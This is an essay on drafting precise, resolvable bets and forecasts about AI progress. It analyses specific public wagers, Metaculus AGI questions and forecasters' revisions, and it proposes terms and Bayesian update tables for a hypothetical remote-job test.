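GPT-4 came out two days before Barnett conceded and averaged 86.4% on MMLU. One commenter treated that as a pass, but the terms required over 80% on each of the exam's 57 tasks. The same commenter thought a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might soon settle the bet, although the milestone concerned the cost of a single training run. Specifying an exact achievement keeps a near miss from counting as a win, but spectators may still announce one. Barnett said he was considering conceding early partly because he did not look forward to "years of people declaring victory early".

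The list defined its eligible systems too loosely for one milestone and too tightly for another. A commenter imagined a kitchen-sized machine that might put the dishes away with hardly any intelligence, using vibrating trays, an electromagnet for the cutlery and a wind tunnel to separate the plates. The driving milestone counted only Tesla, so a flawless self-driving car from Waymo would not have met it.

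Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, tried to avoid both faults in a bet they made in December 2024. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Ten separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Without this cap, a company could spend far more on a one-off demonstration.

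Under Marcus and Brundage's terms, judges also consider whether a task is feasible, so that AI doesn't fail merely because nobody saw a profit in trying. The touch-move prediction about chess videos lacked such a rule and may fail for that reason. But under a feasibility rule, judges must decide what a system nobody has built could have done. Marcus and Brundage have already had to amend two tasks. They added that biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times, and narrowed the task of translating proofs into computer-checkable form after a mathematician objected.

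### Deadline, evidence and judge

The economist Bryan Caplan bet in 2008 that no large member would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not officially leave until 31 January 2020, so he won by thirty days. The argument had been about whether the EU was falling apart, and a month's difference had no bearing on that. A bet needs a hard deadline, but an event that happens a few weeks after the deadline should change a forecast about as much as one that happens a few weeks before it.

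A recent bet on the American economy is a good model for specifying what counts as evidence. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others agreed in August. MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of winning.

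The terms specify one official data series, and nearly every clause prevents a particular dispute. Measuring from the previous peak keeps a rebound after a recession from counting as explosive growth. The population figure includes only humans, in case official statistics ever count AIs as people. If the first estimate is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. Once they have settled, later revisions don't reopen the bet. The weak point is that the parties have yet to choose the neutral arbiter for disputes, so they would have to agree on one while already in a dispute.

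Official statistics can also miss the event that people care about. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan therefore agreed to use world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in any year up to 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. If AIs were building things in outer space for their own purposes, Caplan would count those things as output. Caplan is also the judge, so Karnofsky is relying on him to be honest even if it means losing the bet.

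Such trust is sometimes justified. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, with Litt as judge. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded the $750 in August 2026, before any AI had met the terms, because he expected one to do so very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which turned out to be false. His view of what the bet would show depended on that assumption, although the terms did not.

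If one party to a bet judges the outcome, the other should at least be able to appeal. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) promised to give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI may take each exam only once, which rules out choosing the best of many attempts. Caplan marks the answers as he would a student's, and Barnett wins $500 if at least five earn an A. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking is unfair, the economist Alex Tabarrok can replace the exam with an earlier one. If more than four exams drop out, the bet is off. It is still unclear from the terms whether a win would bring Barnett $500 on top of the $500 he paid at the start or only the return of that money.

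ChatGPT had earned a D on one of these midterms. Three months after the bet, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where 60 was enough for an A (Caplan, *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Caplan declined to concede in that post because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He had first suspected that his own blog post was in the training data. A bet on that exam alone would have left this question open, but the terms call for recent exams, so he could test GPT-4 on one it could not have seen. It scored 74 out of 90 (Caplan, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

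### When nobody can tell who won

Cole Wyeth, who set the threshold about new mathematics, also offered to bet $100 that AI agents would not have replaced human AI engineers by 2027, and to pay $50 if the result was hard to decide. The half payment reduces the amount at stake in a dispute, but it gives the loser a reason to start one, because someone who would otherwise owe money could collect $50 by making the result look unclear. "By 2027" could also mean the beginning or the end of the year, and "replaced" could refer to one team or a whole profession.

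The conditions that void a bet need to be defined as carefully as the achievement it predicts. One forum member wanted to take the 2030 bet on the seven milestones, on the condition that it would be void if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. When OpenAI revealed that it had spent months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, another member asked whether that counted as a slowdown. The first member couldn't say, and also believed the bet was in effect, while Barnett had read the first member's comment only as a statement of interest.

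Some bets stall before the terms are agreed. In the comments on Scott Alexander's forecast about AI and knowledge work, one person was willing to stake $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge-work positions by 2027, but first wanted to know what knowledge work was, whether to count individual workers or types of job, and what it meant to replace someone. Another asked about plumbers, who need a great deal of knowledge but also have to crawl under houses. A third suggested betting on whether graduate unemployment, then about 3%, would exceed 20% at the end of 2027. But that measure could miss graduates who lose office jobs and take other work, and an ordinary recession would also raise it. The bet stalled after someone else pointed out that Alexander had never predicted 90% replacement.

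The participants could have replaced both disputed terms with things to count. "Knowledge work" could be twenty occupations listed by name from the official employment statistics. "Replace" could mean that employment in those occupations falls by half while their output does not fall, a combination that a recession would be unlikely to produce. This prediction would not be quite the same as Alexander's claim, but both sides could look up who had won.

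### Turning "powerful AI" into a test

Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research shows how an outsider can make a statement like that testable. Besides intellectual ability at a Nobel laureate's level, Anthropic's description included working alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at once. Greenblatt asked what a system like that could automate, and arrived at three answers:

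1. practically all AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to what people achieve
2. practically all the remote scientific work in any given company, in most fields
3. the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs

The prediction is clearly false if AIs obviously cannot do any of the three at the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous, since "early 2027" then covers the whole first half of the year. The first item is the easiest to judge, because AI companies would automate their own research as soon as they could and their staff would notice. The others could take longer to settle, but Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to emerge soon even if a company did not release its best system.

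Greenblatt also looked for earlier signs, because waiting until July 2027 would waste two years. The share of code written by AI, which Anthropic's chief executive had predicted, is a poor sign because AI can write most lines while making engineers only 20–40% faster. Greenblatt instead assumed powerful AI would arrive in March 2027 and worked backwards, compressing the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length.

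| Date | What the timetable requires inside a leading AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does practically all AI research and development |

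Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, and expected December 2026 to look like the timetable's March 2026. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of the year, far short of many months, and AI usually does worse on the messy tasks inside a company than on METR's tasks. AI also tends to take a long time to gain the last few missing skills. Greenblatt estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, because it depends on more than engineering.

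In December 2026 the prediction still has almost seven months to run, but it looks likely to fail. Models often finish software tasks of a day or more, which is close to what Greenblatt expected. Under the timetable, AI would be doing practically all research engineering this month, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for a similar milestone centres on 2028. The leading models also could not do Epoch's office work to the standard of an employee. Anthropic's description included proving unsolved theorems, and that part has come true, but mathematics is one discipline out of many.

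Terms have to specify a source because figures for engineers' speedup can differ widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of four, which would put the company ahead of the timetable if the measures are comparable. METR's figure is much lower, below even the 1.3 that the timetable gave for October 2025.

### What Metaculus asks

Many people avoid drafting terms by borrowing them from Metaculus. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and uses a Metaculus question as its criteria. Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions, and they define very different things.

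The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a program to pass for a person in conversation (a weak form of the Turing test), interpret sentences whose pronouns take common sense to understand, score well on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and play an old Atari game. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, assemble a model car from written instructions, score at least 75% on every MMLU task and 90% on average, and score 90% on APPS's interview-level problems.

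Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports Ethan Mollick's count that AI had met three of the four easier conditions, with only the Atari game left. But in his count, GPT-4.5 passed the conversation test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the exam. The question requires one system that can do all four, so passes by three different models can't be combined.

People object that the requirements in these questions are too easy, but also that a single odd requirement can keep a question from resolving. A program could pass the weaker set of requirements and still be unable to hold any job, and the harder set relies on two benchmarks in which Barnett found faults. However, an AI that did every office job in the world would still fail the harder question if it couldn't build the car, and a laboratory with a very capable model may have no reason to spend a week on an Atari game.

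The number of parts that must come true matters as much as what the parts are. If each had an independent 50% chance, all four of Metaculus's conditions would be met about 6% of the time, at least eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks also about 6%, and at least two of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones about 94%. The parts are in fact correlated, because one better model improves many scores, so the true figures would be less extreme. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) set a requirement between these extremes in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They define a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three low revenue figures, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, so trouble at one company would not decide their bet of $5,000 against $25,000.

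Easily measured events may not be the ones worth forecasting. *Broad Timelines* argues that a definition can be "measurable and uncontroversial" without being the best choice. If 1% of remote jobs stay with people for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, a question that requires AI to do 100% of remote jobs would never resolve, however capable AI became. Forecasters can accept some vagueness to stay close to what they care about, but two people who want to settle an argument can accept less.

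### Terms for the remote job

The two colleagues might write in their first draft, "By 6 December 2028, an AI will have held a remote full-time job for six months." Suppose they choose the job of looking after a charity's donors. Four outcomes would each leave them arguing about whether the prediction came true.

In the first case, a charity reports that an AI has done the job since March 2028, but one of its employees has quietly taken over the phone calls and the software supplier's staff have rewritten a fifth of the letters. The draft covers neither situation. The colleagues need to list the job's duties, based on what a person in the job did in 2026, and limit the total time that people inside and outside the charity spend directing or repairing the AI's work.

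Suppose the charity switches to a newer model after three months. The optimist counts one worker who lasted six months, while the sceptic counts two who lasted three months each. Employers will certainly upgrade, and the sceptic's belief is about what AI can do, not about one version of it. The terms should therefore allow upgrades, provided the new version continues from its predecessor's notes and nobody trains it specially for the job.

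If a third charity takes on its AI in August 2028 and all is going well at the deadline, the draft excludes the case. The colleagues may not have noticed that this means the AI has to start by 7 June for its 26 weeks to end by 6 December 2028. Their two-year threshold therefore gives AI only eighteen months to become good enough, so both of them should lower their probability of a pass or move the deadline.

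Finally, suppose an AI company announces that one of its internal systems has been doing such a job since the spring, but shows nobody the records. No charity has tried using AI for the job. The optimist counts the announcement as a pass, while the sceptic dismisses it as advertising. An announcement should count only if the judge can inspect the work. The colleagues also need a third verdict, "untested", for when hardly anyone has tried. The number of trials, rather than anyone's opinion, should determine when that verdict applies, because the loser would always prefer it.

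| Element | Repaired terms |
|---|---|
| Achievement | For 26 consecutive weeks, an AI does the duties that took up at least 90% of a donor officer's hours in 2026, on a list written now |
| Systems | A general-purpose model on public sale; upgrades allowed if the new version works from the old one's notes, with no training for this job |
| Help and cost | At most three hours of human time a week, including the supplier's staff; total cost at most twice the officer's pay |
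| Deadline | The 26 weeks end by 6 December 2028, midnight UTC; evidence may arrive until 6 March 2029 |
| Evidence | The charity's records of work and human time; complaints and lost donors no higher than in the year before |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in AI and a named substitute, both of whom agree in December 2026 to serve |
| Unclear or secret | No credit without records the judge can inspect; "untested" if there is no pass and fewer than three charities ran a trial of four weeks or more |

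The judge will still have to make some judgements, such as whether a difficult donor left because of the AI. But the colleagues would now be asking somebody else to decide a narrow question of fact.

### What money adds and distorts

A stake gives people a reason to read the terms. Barnett examined MATH after he had bet money on it, and the clause in the growth bet about counting only humans appeared a day after the first offer, once the parties were negotiating seriously. A bet also leaves a dated public record. The stake need not be large, and the winner need not receive it. Marcus and Brundage have each pledged to give their full amount to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity.

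The odds are a limited guide to what the bettors believe. At ten to one, Brundage's side makes sense only if the chance of success is above 91%, but Marcus would accept such favourable terms at almost any level of confidence, and the two have asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. A lack of takers is also ambiguous. When someone suggested that the few takers for the 2022 offer showed a gap between what people said and what they believed, Barnett answered that most of them probably hadn't noticed how weak the benchmarks were.

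The most serious distortion affects people who expect upheaval, because they may think winnings will be worth less to them afterwards, or nothing if they expect to be dead. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an optimist with a 60% belief in fast progress thinks AI has about an 18% chance of passing the job test, and the sceptic thinks it has about a 10% chance. If the optimist puts $14 into a $100 pot and the sceptic puts in $86, each expects to gain a little over $4. But if the optimist thinks money will be worth only half as much to them in a world where AI can hold such jobs, they expect to lose about $3.50 on the same bet. The most they would now stake is about $10, barely more than the least the sceptic would accept, so there is almost no bet left that both would take, even though neither has changed their forecast.

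Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so the sceptic usually pays first. Caplan (2017) gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. But the economist Scott Sumner asked how this differed from any other loan, and Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

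The arithmetic supports Sumner. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 after thirteen years, so agreeing to repay $200 would make financial sense only if he saw at least a 35% chance of never having to pay. If his bank charged 6% above inflation, he would have owed about $213, and Caplan's terms would have been better than the bank's even for someone with no fear of AI. Yudkowsky also said that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world's survival. Commenters on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* had similar trouble inferring Colbourn's beliefs from his bet, since he might have accepted partly because he liked the animal charities that would receive the money.

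Long bets also tie up money that could have earned a return, and inflation can reward the loser for paying later. Caplan gave high inflation as another reason not to concede the exam bet early. *Explosive Growth Bet*, his bet on explosive growth by 2043, instead sets his stake as the future value of $2,000 of shares in the S&P 500. That compensates the winner for the wait, and if AI makes companies far more valuable, the payout will be largest in the scenario where Barnett wins.

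If the sceptical colleague paid the optimist $86 now and got back $100 after a failure in two years, the optimist would in effect be borrowing at about 8% a year. Plenty of people borrow at that rate without expecting anything unusual from AI. The payment alone would not show what either believed, so the two should write down their probabilities of a pass alongside the stakes.

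## Changing the threshold after the result

Even when two colleagues have agreed on the terms and the judge, one will probably dislike the verdict. Suppose the judge rules in December 2028 that an AI has held the donor job for 26 weeks. The sceptic looks through the charity's records and says, "Most of this was form letters. It never took much intelligence." The sceptic may have learned something about the job or may be making an excuse, and may not know which.

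Moving the goalposts means replacing a threshold after the result comes in to avoid changing one's view. But people can also have good reasons to change a threshold late, such as learning that the test did not measure what they thought it did. In 2003 a small computer program scored close to the human average on several IQ tests. It had a list of about 25,000 words and was good at filling in missing letters and numbers. Its scores showed how little some of the questions required, much as Deep Blue had done for chess, so nobody had to conclude that the program was as bright as an average adult.

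The AI may also turn out to have met the terms in a way they should have excluded. For example, volunteers may have been rewriting the AI's letters at home while the charity logged only the hours of paid staff. In that case, the AI has not passed the test, though the test itself may be sound.

If volunteers did part of the work, the pass does not count, and the colleagues should rule out such help and run the trial again. If the job took less intelligence than they expected, the pass is weaker evidence of fast progress, but it should almost always still raise the sceptic's belief. On the earlier figures, the sceptic gave AI a 1% chance of passing under slow progress, so a pass raised their belief in fast progress from 30% to 93%. If the records persuade them that 10% would have been more accurate, their belief should still rise to 56%.

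### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To predict anything, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone does not show which. Someone defending the hypothesis can therefore always blame another assumption.

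An optimist who predicts that an AI will hold the donor job also assumes that some charity will try one, that running it will be affordable, and that no new law will forbid it. If the prediction fails, the optimist can blame any of these assumptions and keep believing in fast progress. If it succeeds, a sceptic can still deny that the AI is broadly capable by rejecting the assumption that nobody could build a narrow system for the job.

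Sometimes a prediction does fail because a background assumption was wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, which compared the computing power AI would need with that of the brain, combined many estimates. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten includes the warning that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". A rule against blaming background assumptions would therefore exclude some correct explanations.

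The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a repair to a theory by what it predicts. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was responsible. He calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

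Both repairs protected Newton's theory, but both also gave astronomers a place to look. Lakatos called a series of repairs progressive if each one predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. He called a series degenerating if it only explains away failures after they happen, as when a defender of Vulcan says it must be too small to see, and then says dust must be hiding it. He allowed scientists to keep a theory that was doing badly, since it might recover, provided they admitted its poor record. A sceptic may likewise keep their view after an AI passes the threshold, but they should say plainly that their prediction failed.

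### Three questions for a revision

Lakatos judged theories over decades, and the colleagues need something they can apply in an afternoon. For any proposed change to a threshold, they can ask:

1. Did the person write the excuse down before the result?
2. Would they have accepted the same excuse from the other side?
3. Does it come with a new threshold?

A reason for discounting a result is part of the forecast if the forecaster wrote it down beforehand. In January 2026, for example, Cotra forecast that AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. She required that the AI have no special training for the game and use only generic software that gave it no more help than an existing public experiment did. Someone who rejected a pass because it relied on custom software would have been applying her forecast as written.

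The second question identifies excuses that work in only one direction. In a review of predictions for 2025, the magazine The Argument found that forecasts based on liking or disliking AI had done badly. Someone who dislikes AI may call a success "just pattern-matching" but would never accept "it was just bad luck" for a failure. One test is to write the equivalent excuse for the opposite result and show it to the opponent.

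The new threshold has to include a date and be one that could prove the person proposing it wrong. An excuse that someone thinks of only after the result should meet both the second and third conditions. Even then, it counts against the person, because it shows that they misjudged this test, and they may have misjudged their other tests too.

### Sceptics after a pass

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis predicted that language models would become useful tools but not AGI, because training on problems with checkable answers would not carry over to anything else. Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AIs innovating by themselves would prove misleading or cherry-picked, and that AGI would need a different approach, perhaps in the 2030s. Ruthenis was about 80% confident in this view and expected the alternatives to look much weaker by the end of 2025.

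The essay contained an unusual escape clause. Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics but wrote that, if it did, the consequences were impossible to estimate and "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". This was a better commitment than most sceptics make, but Ruthenis never defined "solved", a weakness shared by many other thresholds. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but P versus NP is still open, so people could disagree about whether the clause applies.

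Ruthenis has since revised part of the case. By late 2026, Ruthenis accepted that current methods would probably produce superhuman hackers and provers, and that language models might eventually invent something as important as the transformer, the design they are built on. Ruthenis also denied having long timelines. But Ruthenis kept the core of the case, arguing that AI's mathematical results so far were "conceptually stale" and that AI would stay much weaker at long-term strategy and open-ended innovation.

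Ruthenis had partly written down the "conceptually stale" objection beforehand, which counts against calling it an excuse. The 2025 essay doubted that faster checking of conjectures would lead to new ways of thinking, even in mathematics, because new ways of thinking are hard to verify. The objection does worse on the second question. If AI had proved nothing and an optimist had pointed to the fresh concepts in its failed attempts, few sceptics would have been impressed. The essay's prediction about innovations also failed, because the 2026 proofs were neither misleading nor cherry-picked in the way it described.

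On the third question, another participant proposed training a model without any material on general relativity, giving it one textbook, and seeing whether it could then do the work of a graduate research assistant. This test would measure a real capability, but it requires an expensive training run that no company has reason to pay for. A cheaper threshold might be that several universities teach a course on a mathematical concept introduced by an AI by the end of 2028. Mathematicians would be slow to organise such courses, so we would learn little from a failure, but it would be hard to call a pass stale.

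After OpenAI's unreleased model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* raised a different objection, that an existing model could already make the same discovery. This is a fair point against treating the result as proof that the unreleased model was a great advance. But someone who had said that AI could not do original mathematics can't use it to defend that claim, because it implies that AI could do so even earlier than the announcement suggested.

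Cole Wyeth, who had set the threshold about new mathematics, responded to defeat more simply. Wyeth had expected METR's measurements to show that recent progress was partly illusory before models reached eight-hour tasks. After Claude Opus 4.6's score decided a bet on that measure, Wyeth wrote that very short timelines were now more likely than not. Wyeth also separated the predictions that had probably failed from those that had held up, and acknowledged that this change of view might be too large. Wyeth then switched to research that could produce results sooner, which is better evidence of a changed mind than the written concession.

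### Short timelines after a miss

Forecasters who postpone their dates for AGI aren't necessarily moving the goalposts, although eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors as "backpedaling" when they postponed the dates in *AI 2027*. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of five years from now. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still five years away, so the predicted date is a year later even though the forecaster has changed nothing.

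A forecaster can't keep postponing a prediction forever, because someone who says "about five years" for fifteen years has seen something happen that had only a one-in-eight chance by their own estimates. The speed of the postponement is also informative. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI moved two years later between April and November 2025. Only about seven months had passed, so he had changed his mind about the pace of progress. His forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, which is reassuring because a forecaster who was only protecting a prediction would postpone every time.

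The *AI 2027* team can also point to the medians they wrote down beforehand. None was earlier than 2028 even when they published the scenario, so they never thought 2027 more likely than not. If 2027 passes without the AI advances in the scenario, that will count against them, but less than the title suggests.

They have also graded themselves, comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. Such grades depend on choices that readers rarely see. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained a score of 17% for the boost that AI gives to AI research. The grader wrote that most of the shortfall came from a change of mind about how large the boost was, not how fast it was growing. The calculation compared a new estimate for February 2026 with an April 2025 estimate that had not been revised.

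Revising the starting estimate can change the score a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the team thought in April 2025 that AI made research 1.20 times as fast, and predicted 1.50 by February 2026. It now thinks the February figure was 1.25. Growth was therefore 0.05 instead of 0.30, which gives a score of 17%. But if the team also now thinks the April figure was 1.10, growth was 0.15, which gives a score of 50%. The 17% score has the advantage of keeping the forecast as published, but a good self-grading would give both.

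Averages can also hide differences between the measures they combine. The same grader noted that a score of 80% for money combined company valuations with revenue, and that revenue was ahead of the scenario. The team's overall figure of 70–90% of the predicted speed supports "somewhat slower than we wrote" and is specific enough to dispute.

"Nearly right" is harder to defend when nobody gives a number. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. Less than eleven months after the deadline, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, so McLau's optimism looks much better than it did at the start of the year. But a sceptic who had said that AI would not prove the hypothesis before 2027 missed by six weeks. If a miss of eleven months counts as nearly right, so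 does a miss of six weeks, and we can no longer use the phrase to judge who understood AI better.

Cotra's review of her own forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) shows how much can depend on borderline cases. For each of five kinds of task, she had named an easier achievement with about an 80% chance by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance, so she expected roughly five of the ten. By 13 August she counted two as clearly achieved, the Pokémon forecast and the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. AI had clearly not organised a wedding for 100 guests. She thought it could probably make a simple visual novel, but she could not tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party.

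The harder mathematical task was to write a paper good enough for a top journal. AI had proved enough by then, but several people doubted that it could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra called the forecast "beaten in spirit". She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, and her verdict counted against her own 20% forecast, so it wasn't self-serving. But if the paper and the visual novel both count, AI was on course to reach six or seven of the ten milestones by the end of the year. If only one counts, it was on course for about five, as she had predicted, and if neither does, about three. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but a simple count supports that only if both are included.

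She also noticed that she had set her two thresholds for video too close together. An AI that can make a coherent four-minute film has probably overcome most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute one, so passing the second threshold would add little evidence beyond passing the first. This is easier to admit before an AI has passed the second threshold.

### What changed forecasters' minds in 2026

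Ryan Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, and gave an unusually full list of reasons in the Redwood Research post. Greenblatt reports that several models in a row had beaten expectations, and that AIs were completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In Greenblatt's own trials on two very large projects, the AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work after an hour or two of written guidance.

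Greenblatt also reported underestimating AI performance on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The 50% time horizon on these tasks seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. Greenblatt's explanation was that an AI can write its own tests for such tasks and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. Where an AI can't check its work, it depends on its judgement, which was still poor and improving more slowly.

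In Lakatos's terms this was a progressive repair, because it led to a new prediction that could fail. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AIs would complete half of such easily checked tasks that would take a person years or decades, but 90% only of those that would take hours or days. Readers can check this prediction this month.

Greenblatt also warns in the post that the milestone has changed. The new forecasts are for "parity", the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Parity is slightly easier to reach than full automation, so Greenblatt gave it 30%, compared with perhaps 26% for the older milestone. Comparing the new 30% with the old 15% would therefore overstate how much the forecast changed.

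A move from 15% to 26% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. The evidence had repeatedly surprised the forecaster, yet it shifted the forecaster's odds only about as much as the Olympiad gold medal shifted the odds between Christiano and Yudkowsky. The colleagues' figure of 30 for the job test is much larger, so they should be sure they believe it.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), from the charity 80,000 Hours, describes a longer swing in expectations. The first reasoning models, in late 2024, made many people expect AGI sooner, but the mood reversed during 2025. Wiblin recalls that those models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, agents were unreliable, and the public considered GPT-5 a flop although it was on trend. By the time he published his explanation of the gloom, Claude Opus 4.5 had persuaded many programmers that agents worked.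 Andrej Karpathy went from calling agents "slop" to comparing them with a powerful alien tool in about two months.

The technology changed less abruptly than people's mood about it. Wiblin points to Epoch's index of general capability, which combines about 40 benchmarks. Since September 2024 the index had been rising two to three times as fast as before, through periods of both pessimism and excitement. Someone who based their views on the index would have changed their mind once, in the autumn of 2024, and little after that.

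The way Wiblin explained his update is a good model for anyone revising a forecast. By July 2026 he had five reasons to expect AGI sooner, including the early arrival of useful agents and the growth of AI companies' revenue. His one reason to expect it later was AI's poor record at messy work. He gave no weight to METR's time horizon doubling every four months, because he had expected that. On balance his timeline shortened by about a year. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved those dates to 2026 and 2028.

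Wiblin also withdrew an argument. In January he had suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would eventually make them too expensive to use. A later Redwood Research analysis found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a person's. His argument had depended on an assumption about cost, and he changed his forecast when that assumption failed.

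He had already written in July that he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and watch messy work instead, so the Riemann proof does not require him to change his view much. His new threshold concerns two real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, that Andon Labs has put AIs in charge of. If the AIs made a profit and competed successfully with human managers, he would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. At the time, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. He still needs to set a date for the threshold and say how long the profit must last.

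### Writing down the size of the update

Forecasters usually don't state in advance how a result would change their larger forecast. Cotra, for example, published the chance of each achievement but not how it would affect her probability of extreme outcomes. When several achievements came early, she was unsure whether to raise that probability, partly because tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Her doubt was reasonable, but she could have accounted for it in a likelihood ratio in January.

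The colleagues can avoid this by filling in a short table before the trial starts. The figures below use their job test and assume a 50% chance that enough charities will try an AI, whichever view is right.

| Verdict | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Sceptic, now 30% | Optimist, now 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30% | 1% | 93% | 98% |
| Enough trials, no pass | 20% | 49% | 15% | 38% |
| Untested | 50% | 50% | 30% | 60% |

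Each colleague should check that the confidence they would have after each possible verdict, weighted by the chance of that verdict, averages out to their present confidence. If it doesn't, they are planning to update on good news but not on bad.

Below the table, each of them should list the objections they might raise and what each objection would change. The sceptic might write that special training for the job would raise the 1% to 10%, so a pass would take them only to 56%. The optimist might write that a law against AIs contacting donors would make a failure count as "untested". They can also add a row for a pass that arrives up to six months late, which should change their views nearly as much as a pass on time.

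A sceptic who doubts a pass can also put a probability on that doubt. Richard Jeffrey, one of Popper's critics, worked out how to update on evidence that is itself uncertain. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that people secretly did the AI's work and that it would have failed without them. The sceptic's new belief in the prediction should be a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the belief that would follow a genuine pass and 20% on the belief that would follow a failure. This comes to about 77%, so the unproven doubt lowers the sceptic's belief by 16 points but doesn't cancel the pass.

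Committing to the final belief is safer than committing to the size of the change. By November 2028 the sceptic may have watched the AI do the job for five months and already moved to 85%. Multiplying those odds by 30 in December would count the same five months twice. The sceptic has promised to be at about 93% once the judge announces a pass, however far they have already moved, unless unrelated evidence has come in. Each colleague should date their own table and keep a copy of the other's.
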